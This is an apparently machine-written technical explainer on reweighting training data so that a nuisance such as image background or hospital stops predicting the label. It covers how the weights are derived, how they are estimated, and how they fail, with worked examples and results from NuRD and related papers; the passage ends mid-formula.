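# Reweighting training data to remove spurious dependence between a nuisance and the label, and how weight estimation fails

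## What the reweighting does and why it can work

A classifier is a model that learns from labeled examples to predict a label from an input. In training it picks up whatever in the input helps to predict the label, including accidental patterns. In the example used throughout *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), cows usually stand on grass in photographs and penguins usually stand near snow, so a classifier can score well by looking at the ground. A relation like this, which holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model, is called a spurious correlation. One remedy is reweighting, which leaves the photographs unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts in training, so that in the weighted data the ground carries no information about the animal.

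An example dataset has 1,000 photographs of birds, 500 of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds. The label, y, is the kind of bird, and the covariates, x, are the pixels. The nuisance, z, is the background, which is water or land. A nuisance is a factor that affects the covariates and whose relation to the label changes from one setting to another. In these photographs, the background matches the bird 90% of the time.

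| | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Landbird | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A rule that predicts the label from the background alone gets 900 of the 1,000 right. On a second collection, where the background matches the bird only 10% of the time, the same rule gets 100 right.

### Settings that differ only in the background

To say what a good classifier would be here, one has to say which settings it should cope with. Puli and colleagues define a nuisance-varying family, a set of distributions that all have the form

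p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z|y) · p(x|y, z)

The subscript D marks the member of the family. Only p_D(z|y), how often each kind of bird appears on each background, varies between members. How common each kind of bird is, p(y), stays the same, and so does p(x|y, z), which describes what photographs of a given bird on a given background look like. The definition also requires every background to have some chance of appearing with every label. Real settings can differ in other ways, such as the camera or the mix of species, and then the family describes them only roughly.

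The training photographs come from the member where the background matches 90% of the time. Other members include the collection with a 10% match and one with a 50% match, which is the rate expected by chance.

Puli and colleagues score a model by the probability it gives to the correct labels, and they compare it with a baseline that ignores the image and always predicts the overall label frequencies p(y). A model that scores below this baseline would have done better by ignoring the image. This can happen even to a model that is optimal on its training distribution. In a small example with normally distributed variables, they prove that the ideal predictor for one member of the family does worse than the baseline on the member where the nuisance's relation to the label has the opposite sign.

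### Why ordinary training relies on the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the unweighted average loss on the training examples. It therefore favours models that use the background if doing so lowers that average.

Suppose the birds are small and often half hidden, so that their visible shape indicates the right label only 75% of the time, whatever the background. Shape then gives odds of 3 to 1 for the label it indicates, and the background gives odds of 9 to 1. With equal numbers of each bird, and with shape and background independent given the label, the odds multiply. They are 27 to 1 when the two cues agree, and 3 to 1 in favour of the background when they disagree. The best possible predictor for the training distribution therefore always predicts the label the background indicates. The table compares it with a predictor that uses shape alone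 and with the one that ignores the picture. Each entry gives accuracy and then average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so lower is better).

| Predictor | 90% match (training) | 50% match | 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background, optimal for training | 90%, 0.28 | 50%, 0.99 | 10%, 1.70 |
| Shape alone | 75%, 0.56 | 75%, 0.56 | 75%, 0.56 |
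| Label frequencies only | 50%, 0.69 | 50%, 0.69 | 50%, 0.69 |

Using the background halves the training loss, but it makes the predictor worse than guessing once the background matches the label no more often than chance. The training loss does not reveal this problem.

Puli and colleagues built almost exactly this situation in Colored-MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The digit's shape determined the label 75% of the time, and its colour matched the label 90% of the time. ERM reached 90% accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution and 10% on a test set with the colours reversed, the same as a model that used only colour would get.

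That case is easy to explain because colour really was the better clue, but bird photographs are harder to explain. On a set with the same 90% match as the running example, ERM scored 91% on the training distribution and 66% after the relation was flipped. A model that Puli and colleagues trained on photographs without that relation reached 90% on the flipped test set. ERM therefore relied on the background even though the birds were recognisable.

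Part of the reason is the order in which networks learn. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on strings of plus and minus ones. The label depends exactly on whether the first two entries differ. The third entry agrees with the label only most of the time, but it is simpler to use because the network doesn't have to combine two entries. They prove that the weight on the third entry grows exponentially fast at first. The network then classifies most examples with a comfortable margin, so the gradients shrink and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 on the others, even with enough examples to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

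The theorem applies only when the share of disagreeing examples shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, so it doesn't cover a fixed share such as the 10% in the bird photographs. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while also keeping the shortcut. Learning the true rule in that case seems to depend on training for long enough and on enough data.

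*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) also links the features a learner uses to the amount of data. It treats learning as compression, so a complex rule, which takes longer to describe, is worth using only if it predicts the labels well enough to shorten the total description. With few examples, a crude shortcut gives the shorter total. As examples are added, the learner moves on to complex features if they save enough on the labels, but these can also be unreliable cues from the surroundings. Adding more photographs with the same 90% match therefore won't reliably fix the problem.

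Larger models are not a remedy either. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images to text, using them as classifiers without further training. Parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general benchmark. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model, the correlation with accuracy on the worst-served group of images was 0.05. When only model size varied, larger models scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars, though individual comparisons on that group split almost evenly between gains and losses. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness better than model size did. These models did not learn the car task by ERM, so the result bears on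 reweighting only indirectly, but it suggests that the remedy has to come from the data.

### Deriving the weights

If the trouble is that label and background go together, the obvious wish is for data in which they do not. Puli and colleagues call the distribution of such data the nuisance-randomised distribution. Writing q for it and p for the training distribution,

q(x, y, z) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x|y, z)

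In the reweighted data, labels and backgrounds keep their overall frequencies but are independent of each other, and the distribution of photographs for a given bird and background is unchanged. Taking p(z) from the training data is convenient, but any other choice would also make labels and backgrounds independent, and the theory holds as long as every background keeps a positive probability.

We usually can't photograph 250 birds of each kind on each background, so we use weights to estimate averages under q from data drawn from p.

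1. Start from the definition: q(x, y, z) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x|y, z).
2. Multiply by p(y|z)/p(y|z), which equals one: q(x, y, z) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x|y, z) · p(y|z)/p(y|z).
3. Regroup the factors: q(x, y, z) = [p(y)/p(y|z)] · p(z) · p(y|z) · p(x|y, z).
4. The last three factors multiply to the training distribution: q(x, y, z) = [p(y)/p(y|z)] · p(x, y, z).

The term in brackets is the importance weight, w = p(y)/p(y|z). For any quantity that depends on x, y and z, the average under q equals the average under p of w times that quantity. If the quantity is a classifier's loss, the weighted training loss therefore estimates its loss on nuisance-randomised data. Setting the quantity to the constant 1 shows that the weights average one under p, so they shift emphasis between photographs without increasing the total weight.

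Line 2 divides by p(y|z), so it implicitly requires every label to occur with every background in the training distribution. If there had been no waterbirds on land, reweighting could not have added them.

This is a special case of a general identity. The expected loss under a target distribution equals the expected loss under the source distribution when each loss is multiplied by the ratio of the target density to the source density (Feng and Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning). Their lecture covers covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input does not, so the ratio is between input densities. For photographs, that would mean estimating densities over many thousands of pixels. Much of the method's appeal is that, in the nuisance-varying family, both distributions share the factor p(x|y, z), so it cancels and the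 ratio depends only on the label and the nuisance.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, write the weight differently, as p(y)p(z)/p(y, z): the frequency a combination would have under independence, divided by the frequency it does have. (Their letter for the nuisance is v, and they call the target the unconfounded distribution.) The two expressions are the same function. By the definition of conditional probability p(y|z) = p(y, z)/p(z), and substituting this gives

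p(y)/p(y|z) = p(y) · p(z)/p(y, z)

The nuisance determines which form is easier to use. With two backgrounds and two labels, one can count the examples in each of the four cells and use the joint ratio. Counting doesn't work if the nuisance is a strip of pixels along the edge of the image, because hardly any value occurs twice. The conditional form then needs only a model that predicts y from z, so one doesn't have to estimate the probability of the strip.

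### The weights in the example

Each label makes up half of the photographs, so p(y) = 0.5. Of the 500 photographs with a water background, 450 show waterbirds, so p(y|z) is 0.9 for a waterbird on water and 0.1 for a landbird on water. On land, these probabilities are swapped. A photograph whose background matches the bird therefore gets weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and one whose background doesn't match gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The joint ratio gives the same weights, 0.25/0.45 = 0.556 and 0.25/0.05 = 5.

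| Cell | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.556 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.556 | 250 |

Each of the four cells now has a total weight of 250, and the weights still sum to 1,000. Each mismatched photograph counts nine times as much as a matched one, and the 100 mismatched photographs together have half of the total weight.

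### What happens to features of the background

Among the weighted photographs with a water background, there are 250 waterbirds and 250 landbirds, so the background alone does not help a classifier predict which type of bird is shown. But the classifier's input is pixels, some of which depend on the background in a noisy way, so the argument has to cover those pixels too.

Suppose that a blue lower edge appears in 80% of photographs taken on water and in 10% of those taken on land, regardless of the bird. In the raw data, 365 waterbird photographs have a blue edge (80% of 450 plus 10% of 50) and 85 landbird photographs do, so a photograph with a blue edge shows a waterbird 81% of the time. In the weighted data, the count is 225 for each kind of bird (80% of 250 plus 10% of 250), so the blue edge no longer predicts the kind of bird.

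The same holds for any feature h that depends only on the background and on noise unrelated to the bird. Once z is known, h adds no information about y, and z itself does not predict y under q, because q(y|z) = p(y). Averaging over the backgrounds compatible with h therefore gives q(y|h) = p(y). Correct weights remove the predictive value of all such features at once, so there is no need to list them.

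After reweighting, the background contributes odds of 1 to 1, and shape still contributes 3 to 1. The best predictor for the weighted data is the one in the middle row of the earlier table, which is 75% accurate on every member of the family. On data like the training set, it gives up 15 points of accuracy, so reweighting is a poor choice for someone who is confident that the background will keep matching the bird 90% of the time.

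Makar and colleagues prove a general version of this for binary labels and a binary nuisance. They assume that the label affects the input only through a part that the nuisance does not affect, and that this part can in principle be recovered exactly from the whole input. In the photographs, that part would be the bird. Under this assumption, the best predictor for the unconfounded distribution uses only that part. Its expected loss is the same on every distribution in the family, and no other predictor whose loss is constant across the family does better. Puli and colleagues drop this assumption and find that weighting alone may then not be enough, because features that mix label and nuisance can stay predictive after weighting. Both results assume exact weights and unlimited data.

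### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians used this idea long before image classifiers existed. They weight each person in a sample by the inverse of the probability of selecting that person, a practice usually traced to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, because a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients then mixes the effect of the drug with that of the illness.

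Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment the patient received, given the patient's measured condition. They call the result a pseudopopulation, in which a patient with weight 4 counts as four copies. Their worked example has 500 patients in two groups. In the group of 400, 360 received treatment and 40 did not, the same 90 to 10 split as in the bird photographs. The weights are 1.11 for the treated and 10 for the untreated, so each set counts as 400 patients. In the other group, 50 were treated and 50 were not, so every weight is 2. Risk is 40 percentage points lower among the treated in the raw data and 32 points lower in the pseudopopulation. The 32-point difference is the true effect if the measured condition accounts for all the confounding.

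Robins and colleagues also give a "stabilised" weight, which has the overall probability of the treatment in its numerator and generally varies less between patients. If the label takes the place of the treatment and the nuisance takes the place of the patient's condition, this weight is p(y)/p(y|z). For the birds, the unstabilised weights, 1/p(y|z), would be 1.11 and 10, double the 0.556 and 5 above, because each label has probability one half.

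The same ratio appears in research on fairness, where a sensitive attribute such as sex takes the place of the background in the bird photographs. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing, which they credit to an earlier paper. Each record's weight is the frequency its combination of class and sensitive attribute would have if the two were independent, divided by the observed frequency. In their example, four of five male job applicants succeeded and two of five female applicants did. Successful men get weight 0.75 and unsuccessful men 2, while successful women get 1.5 and unsuccessful women 0.67. In the weighted data, both sexes succeed equally often.

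Two 2021 papers, one by Puli and colleagues and one by Makar and colleagues (conference version 2022), independently introduced these weights as a way to counter nuisance-induced spurious correlations. Both combine the weights with a penalty that discourages the classifier from encoding the nuisance. Makar and colleagues work with a nuisance that takes two values, so they can compute the weights by counting. Puli and colleagues' method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), allows a nuisance as complex as the border of an image, so it has to train one model to produce the weights before training another to predict the label.

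## Choosing the nuisance and checking the assumptions behind it

To compute the weights for the birds, one must know the background of every photograph. In general, no algorithm can work out from the photographs and labels alone which feature is unreliable, as Puli, Joshi and colleagues prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), a follow-up to the NuRD paper.

They prove that every learning algorithm fails on some nuisance-varying family, even though one fixed predictor is 90% accurate on every member of that family. Given only x and y from one member, the algorithm does no better than chance on some other member, however many examples it has. The 90% predictor is the best one for the nuisance-randomised distribution, so someone who knew z could find it by reweighting.

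### Why inputs and labels are not enough

The proof uses two families that can produce identical training data. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a pair of numbers, each +1 or −1. In family A, the first number is the real clue and agrees with the label 90% of the time in every member. The second number is the nuisance, and its probability ρ of agreeing with the label differs between members. Family B is the same except that the two numbers swap roles.

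1. Draw the training data from the member of family A with ρ = 0.9. Both numbers now agree with the label 90% of the time. The member of family B with ρ = 0.9 has exactly the same distribution, so nothing in the data reveals which family they came from.
2. The input has four possible values, which allows 16 predictors. Puli and colleagues compute the accuracy of all 16 on the members of family A with ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. Only the rule "predict the first number" beats 50% on both, with 90% each time.
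3. In family B the first number is the nuisance. When ρ = 0 it is always the opposite of the label, so the same rule gets nothing right.

An algorithm that returns the right rule for family A therefore fails on family B, and vice versa. (Strictly, the definition of a family excludes ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, because every nuisance value must have some chance of occurring with every label. Using 0.01 and 0.99 instead changes each accuracy by at most one point and doesn't change the conclusion.) If shape and ground each match the label 90% of the time, a set of bird photographs could, statistically, equally be a set of landscapes with 10% of the labels wrong.

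In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in a different way and tested it. In their version of Colored-MNIST, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while its colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another. They also built a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the stable feature, agreeing with the label 85% of the time, and shape's agreement varies between 70% and 80%. When the training environments are pooled, shape, colour and label have the same joint distribution in both datasets. In the test data, the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

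| Method | Given the environment of each image? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF (learning from failure) gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. EIIL infers artificial environments from the behaviour of an ERM model. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Only IRM, which had the extra information, did well on both datasets. EIIL did well on the ordinary dataset because it assumes that ordinary training relies on the nuisance, which happened to be true there. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, who proposed EIIL in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), acknowledge that the best split requires either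 knowing the spurious feature or having a reference model that extracts it.

The assumption often holds, and it is useful when it does. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains a network on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and then blurs each training image to see whether the prediction flips. The idea is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule (the background) and memorises the exceptions, which makes its predictions on them fragile. Blurring flipped the prediction for about 70% of the images whose background did not match the bird, and for under 8% of the rest. Using these flips to rebalance the data raised accuracy on the worst of the four bird-and-background groups from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. These results come from one dataset and one random seed, and the procedure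 cannot determine whether the shared rule is the background or the bird.

The assumption holds less well when the spurious correlation is weaker. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to examples that an ERM model misclassifies. Puli and colleagues found that JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.0% to 86.5%. When they made the background predict the label only 75% of the time, the gain shrank to 2.5 points, from 76.1% to 78.6%.

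Measuring how strongly each feature predicts the label does not show which one is the nuisance either. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of acted emotions, superficial visual features had about as much mutual information with the label as facial expressions did. For fine-tuned models, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a guarantee for recovering a spurious factor without labels, but it provides no assurance where its assumptions fail, and the practical advice is to inspect the candidates and use domain judgement.

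Data from several environments can replace knowledge of z, provided that the environments differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a linear model with normally distributed variables, no amount of data identifies the stable features if the nuisance has the same relation to the label in every environment. Three bird collections that all have a 90% match are therefore no more useful for this purpose than one.

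### Where z can come from

The simplest z is a recorded attribute, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled images from these two by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one.) A network could also identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly, classifying 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images correctly. The hospital therefore affects x and predicts y, for reasons that have little to do with any particular patient's lungs.

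Zech and colleagues also, in effect, tested this choice. They drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rate at one hospital was roughly ten times the rate at the other, the model performed better on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from the third system, in Indiana. When the rates were equal, its performance in Indiana was consistent with its performance at the two hospitals. A cohort with equal rates is nuisance-randomised data, obtained by selecting patients instead of weighting them.

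The drawback of a recorded attribute is that it covers only what somebody thought to write down.

If nobody recorded the nuisance, part of the input may reveal it. In the 2021 NuRD paper, Puli and colleagues used the outer 14 pixels of each bird photograph as z, a border that makes up 23% of the image. For chest X-rays shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, they used the outer 4 pixels. A scanner alters the whole X-ray, so cropping cannot remove its influence, but the border contains traces of the scanner and no physiological signs of pneumonia. So z can leave out parts of the input that the nuisance affects, as long as it reveals the nuisance's value and contains no legitimate evidence of the label. But the more information z contains, the more likely it is that some labels almost never occur with some of its values.

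Choosing a border requires some knowledge of where the nuisance appears. People often know more about what defines the label, such as what makes a bird a bird, and semantic corruptions rely on that knowledge.

### Destroying the meaning and keeping the nuisance

Puli and colleagues define semantic features, x*, as the parts of the input whose relation to the label is stable, such as the shape of a wing. A semantic corruption is a transformation T(x), possibly random, that in every member of the family carries no information about x* once z is known. Then p(y|T(x), z) = p(y|z), which means the corrupted image adds no information about the label beyond what the nuisance provides.

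A blank image satisfies this definition but is useless, because the weights are correct only if T(x) also keeps everything in the nuisance that helps predict the label, so that p(y|T(x), z) = p(y|T(x)). When both conditions hold, p(y|T(x)) equals p(y|z), so one can train the weight model on corrupted images without recording z.

The paper gives a small example where this works exactly. The input is three numbers, two equal to z and one equal to −z, and the label is the position of the odd one out. Shuffling the numbers removes all information about the label, but their product is −z³ in any order, so z remains fully recoverable.

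For photographs, the counterpart is to cut the image into small squares and shuffle them. That breaks up wings and webbed feet but leaves patches of water looking like water. Other corruptions mask the centre of the image, remove its low frequencies, or blank out its brightest pixels. (A heart on an X-ray is a bright, fairly uniform object, so the last two remove much of it.)

Puli and colleagues tested these corruptions with the reweighting form of NuRD. The Waterbirds task had 3,020 training, 756 validation and 800 test photographs, with equal numbers of each kind of bird. The background matched the bird in 90% of the training and validation photographs and 10% of the test photographs. The medical task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using 18,000 training, 2,000 validation and 1,000 test X-rays. In training, 90% of the cardiomegaly images came from the MIMIC collection and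 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test set reversed these proportions. The weight model and the predictor were both small networks on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. When the hospital was known, Puli and colleagues instead estimated p(y|z) by averaging the labels at each hospital. The table gives mean test accuracy over ten random seeds.

| What the weight model used | Waterbirds | Cardiomegaly |
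|---|---|---|
| Recorded nuisance | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Masked centre | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Brightest pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Random noise added | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random crop | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| No weights (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On the birds, shuffled patches matched the recorded background to within the error of about one point. On the X-rays, they closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and the recorded hospital. For comparison, Puli and colleagues included random noise and random crops, which are ordinary image augmentations. They say noise did well on the birds because the background fills most of the picture, so noise obscures the bird first.

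They chose the strength of each corruption using validation data weighted to make the label and nuisance independent. When they shuffled patches, patch size made little difference. With patches from 7 to 56 pixels wide, accuracy stayed between 82.5% and 86.9% on the birds and between 74.3% and 77.0% on the X-rays. When they blanked out bright pixels, accuracy was far more sensitive to the brightness threshold. On the X-rays, it fell from 71.0% to 57.1%, well below ERM, as they raised the threshold and so removed fewer pixels.

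To see how much information about the bird remains after shuffling, they trained models on shuffled photographs in which bird and background were independent, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from the bird itself.

| Patch width in pixels | Accuracy from the bird alone |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 86% |
| 112 | 76% |
| 56 | 73% |
| 28 | 64% |
| 14 | 58% |
| 7 | 57% |

On the original training data, models given patches smaller than 28 pixels still predicted the label correctly at least 85% of the time, so they were relying mostly on the background. The 57% accuracy at the smallest size means that the patches still show some of the bird, since a beak can fit inside one.

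The right corruption depends on what the nuisance looks like. In another of their experiments, a digit sits in the middle of the image, surrounded by patches whose colours depend on both the digit and the patch's position. Masking the centre gave 71.1% test accuracy, against 51.7% for ERM. Shuffling would have been the wrong choice because it scrambles the positions, which destroys the nuisance. The same can happen with ordinary photographs. If dogs often appear beside cows, shuffling destroys the dog along with the cow, so the weights don't remove the link between dogs and the label "cow".

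The approach also applies to text, where meaning depends heavily on word order. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Puli and colleagues shuffled short runs of words to train the biased model used in debiased focal loss, a related remedy that reduces the weight of examples the biased model gets right. On HANS, a test set built to expose shortcuts such as counting shared words, this method reached 68.4%, compared with 69.3% when the shortcuts were known and 63.6% for ERM.

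### How far a substitute for z can lead the weights astray

Real corruptions are never perfect, so it matters how errors in T(x) pass into the weighted data. Write q(y, x) for the nuisance-randomised distribution and q_T(y, x) for what results from using p(y)/p(y|T(x)) as the weight. Puli and colleagues bound the L1 distance between them, which is the total absolute difference in probability and runs from 0 to 2:

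‖q − q_T‖₁ ≤ m · ε

Both quantities on the right are averages under the nuisance-randomised distribution (and over any randomness in T):

- m² is an upper bound on the average of 1/p(y|T(x))². It is large when the corrupted image makes some labels look very unlikely, which is also when the weights are large.
- ε² is the average of [p(y|T(x)) − p(y|z)]², the squared gap between the probability the weight model should give and the one it would give with perfect estimation from T(x).

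The proof starts from the difference between the two distributions, which comes from the term 1/p(y|z) − 1/p(y|T(x)). This term equals [p(y|T(x)) − p(y|z)] divided by the product of the two probabilities. Dividing by p(y|z) turns the training distribution into the nuisance-randomised one, as in the derivation of the weights. The remaining term is at most the average, under q, of |p(y|T(x)) − p(y|z)| / p(y|T(x)), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by m times ε.

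In the running example, suppose that shuffled photographs indicate the right background 95% of the time, and that the errors are due purely to the luck of the shuffle. The background they indicate then matches the bird in 86% of the training photographs (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), so p(y|T(x)) is 0.86 or 0.14 where it should be 0.9 or 0.1. This gives m = 5.1, ε = 0.17 and a bound of 0.89, while the actual distance is 0.32. A fair part of the spurious correlation remains, since the actual background matches the bird 66% of the time in the weighted data, when it should be 50%.

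The available data are enough to bound m, which need be no larger than the largest value of 1/p(y|T(x)). But ε cannot be measured without the nuisance, because it contains p(y|z) and is an average over a distribution that one needs z to construct. The accuracy with which T(x) predicts the label cannot replace this measurement. High accuracy may mean that the corruption kept the nuisance or that it failed to destroy the bird, and by the impossibility theorem the training data cannot in general distinguish the two. Recording the background for a few hundred photographs would give a rough estimate of ε and allow the test of shuffled birds described above.

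### Perfect weights for the wrong target

The preceding sections are about estimating p(y|z) accurately. Even with exact weights, the reweighted data can be misleading if the nuisance z or the family is badly chosen.

One mistake is to leave out a nuisance. Weights computed from z are the same for every example with a given label and value of z, so they cannot change how any other factor u is distributed within such a group: q(u|y, z) = p(u|y, z). Suppose that in each of two hospitals 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones were lying down for their X-ray. Weighting by hospital leaves those shares unchanged, so lying down still favors illness by 4 to 1. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* describes a similar case with COVID-19, in which a model learned to identify whether patients were lying down or standing instead of whether they had the disease. Zech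 and colleagues found that networks can also identify which department within a hospital took the image, and departments can differ widely in how ill their patients are. The remedy is to add the missing factor to z, if it was recorded. Benchmarks rarely test for this problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for instance, treats a single two-valued confounder at a time, though it acknowledges that several can be active at once.

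The opposite mistake is a z that contains real evidence of the label. The extreme case is to use the whole image as z. The weight is then p(y)/p(y|x), and in the weighted data

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p(y)/p(y|x) = p(y)

so with perfect weights there is nothing left to learn. When Puli and colleagues ran NuRD with a weight model trained on uncorrupted bird photographs, test accuracy was under 70%, about the same as ERM, against nearly 87% with small shuffled patches. A border that often includes a wingtip would do the same kind of damage on a smaller scale.

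The mistake can be harder to see in language data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a film review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation words. "Not" alone doesn't make a review negative, but even an ideal reader has to take account of it. Punctuation is a sensible z. If z is negation, the weights remove the overall association between negation and the label, but a predictor could still use the word together with its context. A penalty that stops the predictor from encoding z at all, like the one NuRD adds, would remove information the predictor needs.

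The family also holds p(x|y, z) fixed, and this assumption can be wrong. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published COVID-19 classifiers it surveyed took their images without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A clinic for adults will X-ray healthy adults, and reweighting children's X-rays cannot produce images of adult chests. Adding age to z does not help, because the training data have no adults without the disease to upweight.

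Less drastic versions are probably common. In Zech and colleagues' data, curators in Indiana labelled the X-rays by hand from the written reports, a rule-based program labelled those from NIH, and a statistical model fitted to 405 reports labelled those from Mount Sinai. Patients at Mount Sinai were also 16 years older on average than those at NIH. "An image with pneumonia" is therefore not quite the same thing at each site. A model trained only on Mount Sinai data could not exploit differences between hospitals, yet its AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Departments or other omitted factors may explain part of that fall, so it can't be attributed to a change in p(x|y, z) alone, but it shows that balancing the hospitals would not have been enough.

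### When the label becomes rarer or more common

The family also holds p(y) fixed, but a shift in p(y) can be corrected for. This shift can be large. In Zech and colleagues' data, the rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. If nothing else differed, an X-ray that had a 50% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have about a 2% probability in Indiana, because the prior odds are about fifty times lower.

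In the 2021 paper, Puli and colleagues address the case where the new label frequencies, p_new(y), are known. They first weight each training example by p_new(y)/p(y), which moves the training data into a family with the new label frequencies and leaves p(z|y) and p(x|y, z) unchanged. They then apply the usual method to the weighted data, from which they recompute the probability of the label given z.

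A shortcut is to put the new label frequency directly in the numerator and use the weight p_new(y)/p(y|z). This works because z can have any distribution that gives every value a positive probability. Multiplying the training distribution by this weight gives p_new(y) · p(z) · p(x|y, z), in which label and nuisance are again independent.

Suppose the bird classifier is meant for a region where only 20% of the birds are waterbirds. The table gives the weighted counts, calculated both ways.

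| Cell | Photographs | After the label correction | After the nuisance weights too | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 180 | 52 | 100 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 148 | 100 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 80 | 208 | 400 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 720 | 592 | 400 |

Both routes end with 200 waterbirds and 800 landbirds, and within each route both types of bird have the same mix of backgrounds. The routes differ only in the overall share of water backgrounds, 26% or 50%.

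The correction changes what the best predictor does. When the birds are half hidden and shape gives odds of only 3 to 1, the odds that a bird with a waterbird-like shape in this region is a waterbird are 3 to 4, so landbird is still the better guess. Always guessing "landbird" is right 80% of the time, while a predictor trained for equal numbers follows the shape and is right 75% of the time.

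## Estimating the weights from the training data

The numerator of the weight p(y)/p(y|z) is easy to estimate as the share of training examples with label y. The denominator is harder, and the best way to estimate it depends mostly on how many different values the nuisance takes.

### Counting the cells

With few values, counting is enough. Let n be the number of examples, n_y the number with label y, n_z the number with nuisance value z, and n_yz the number with both. The estimated weight is then

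w = (n_y · n_z) / (n · n_yz)

This method requires no training or tuning. If every combination of label and nuisance values appears in the training set, the weights make the label and nuisance exactly independent in that set.

Weights estimated by counting are least reliable in small cells. Suppose the photographs come from 50 locations, with 20 from each, and each bird has a 90% chance of being the location's usual kind. A location then averages two exceptions, but by chance it may have one or four. Counting gives a lone exception a weight of 10 and each of four exceptions a weight of 2.5, although the true weight is 5 in both cases. About one location in eight has no exceptions (0.9²⁰ = 0.12).

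Smoothing reduces this noise by adding k imaginary examples, with the overall label frequencies, to every nuisance value:

p̂(y|z) = (n_yz + k · p(y)) / (n_z + k)

With k = 2, the lone exception's weight falls from 10 to 5.5, and the weight of each of the four falls from 2.5 to 2.2. A larger k pulls all the weights closer to 1, and a weight of 1 means no reweighting. Smoothing cannot help where a location has no exceptions, because there is no photograph to give the weight to.

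Pulling weights towards 1 can pay off even for someone who knows the true weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, show this for a linear regression in which two groups differ only in their intercept. One group's share is p_tr in the training data and p_te in the target distribution. Exact weights would raise its share of the total weight to p_te, but the expected loss on the target is lowest at

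p* = (p_te + η · p_tr) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n · δ² · p_tr · (1 − p_tr))

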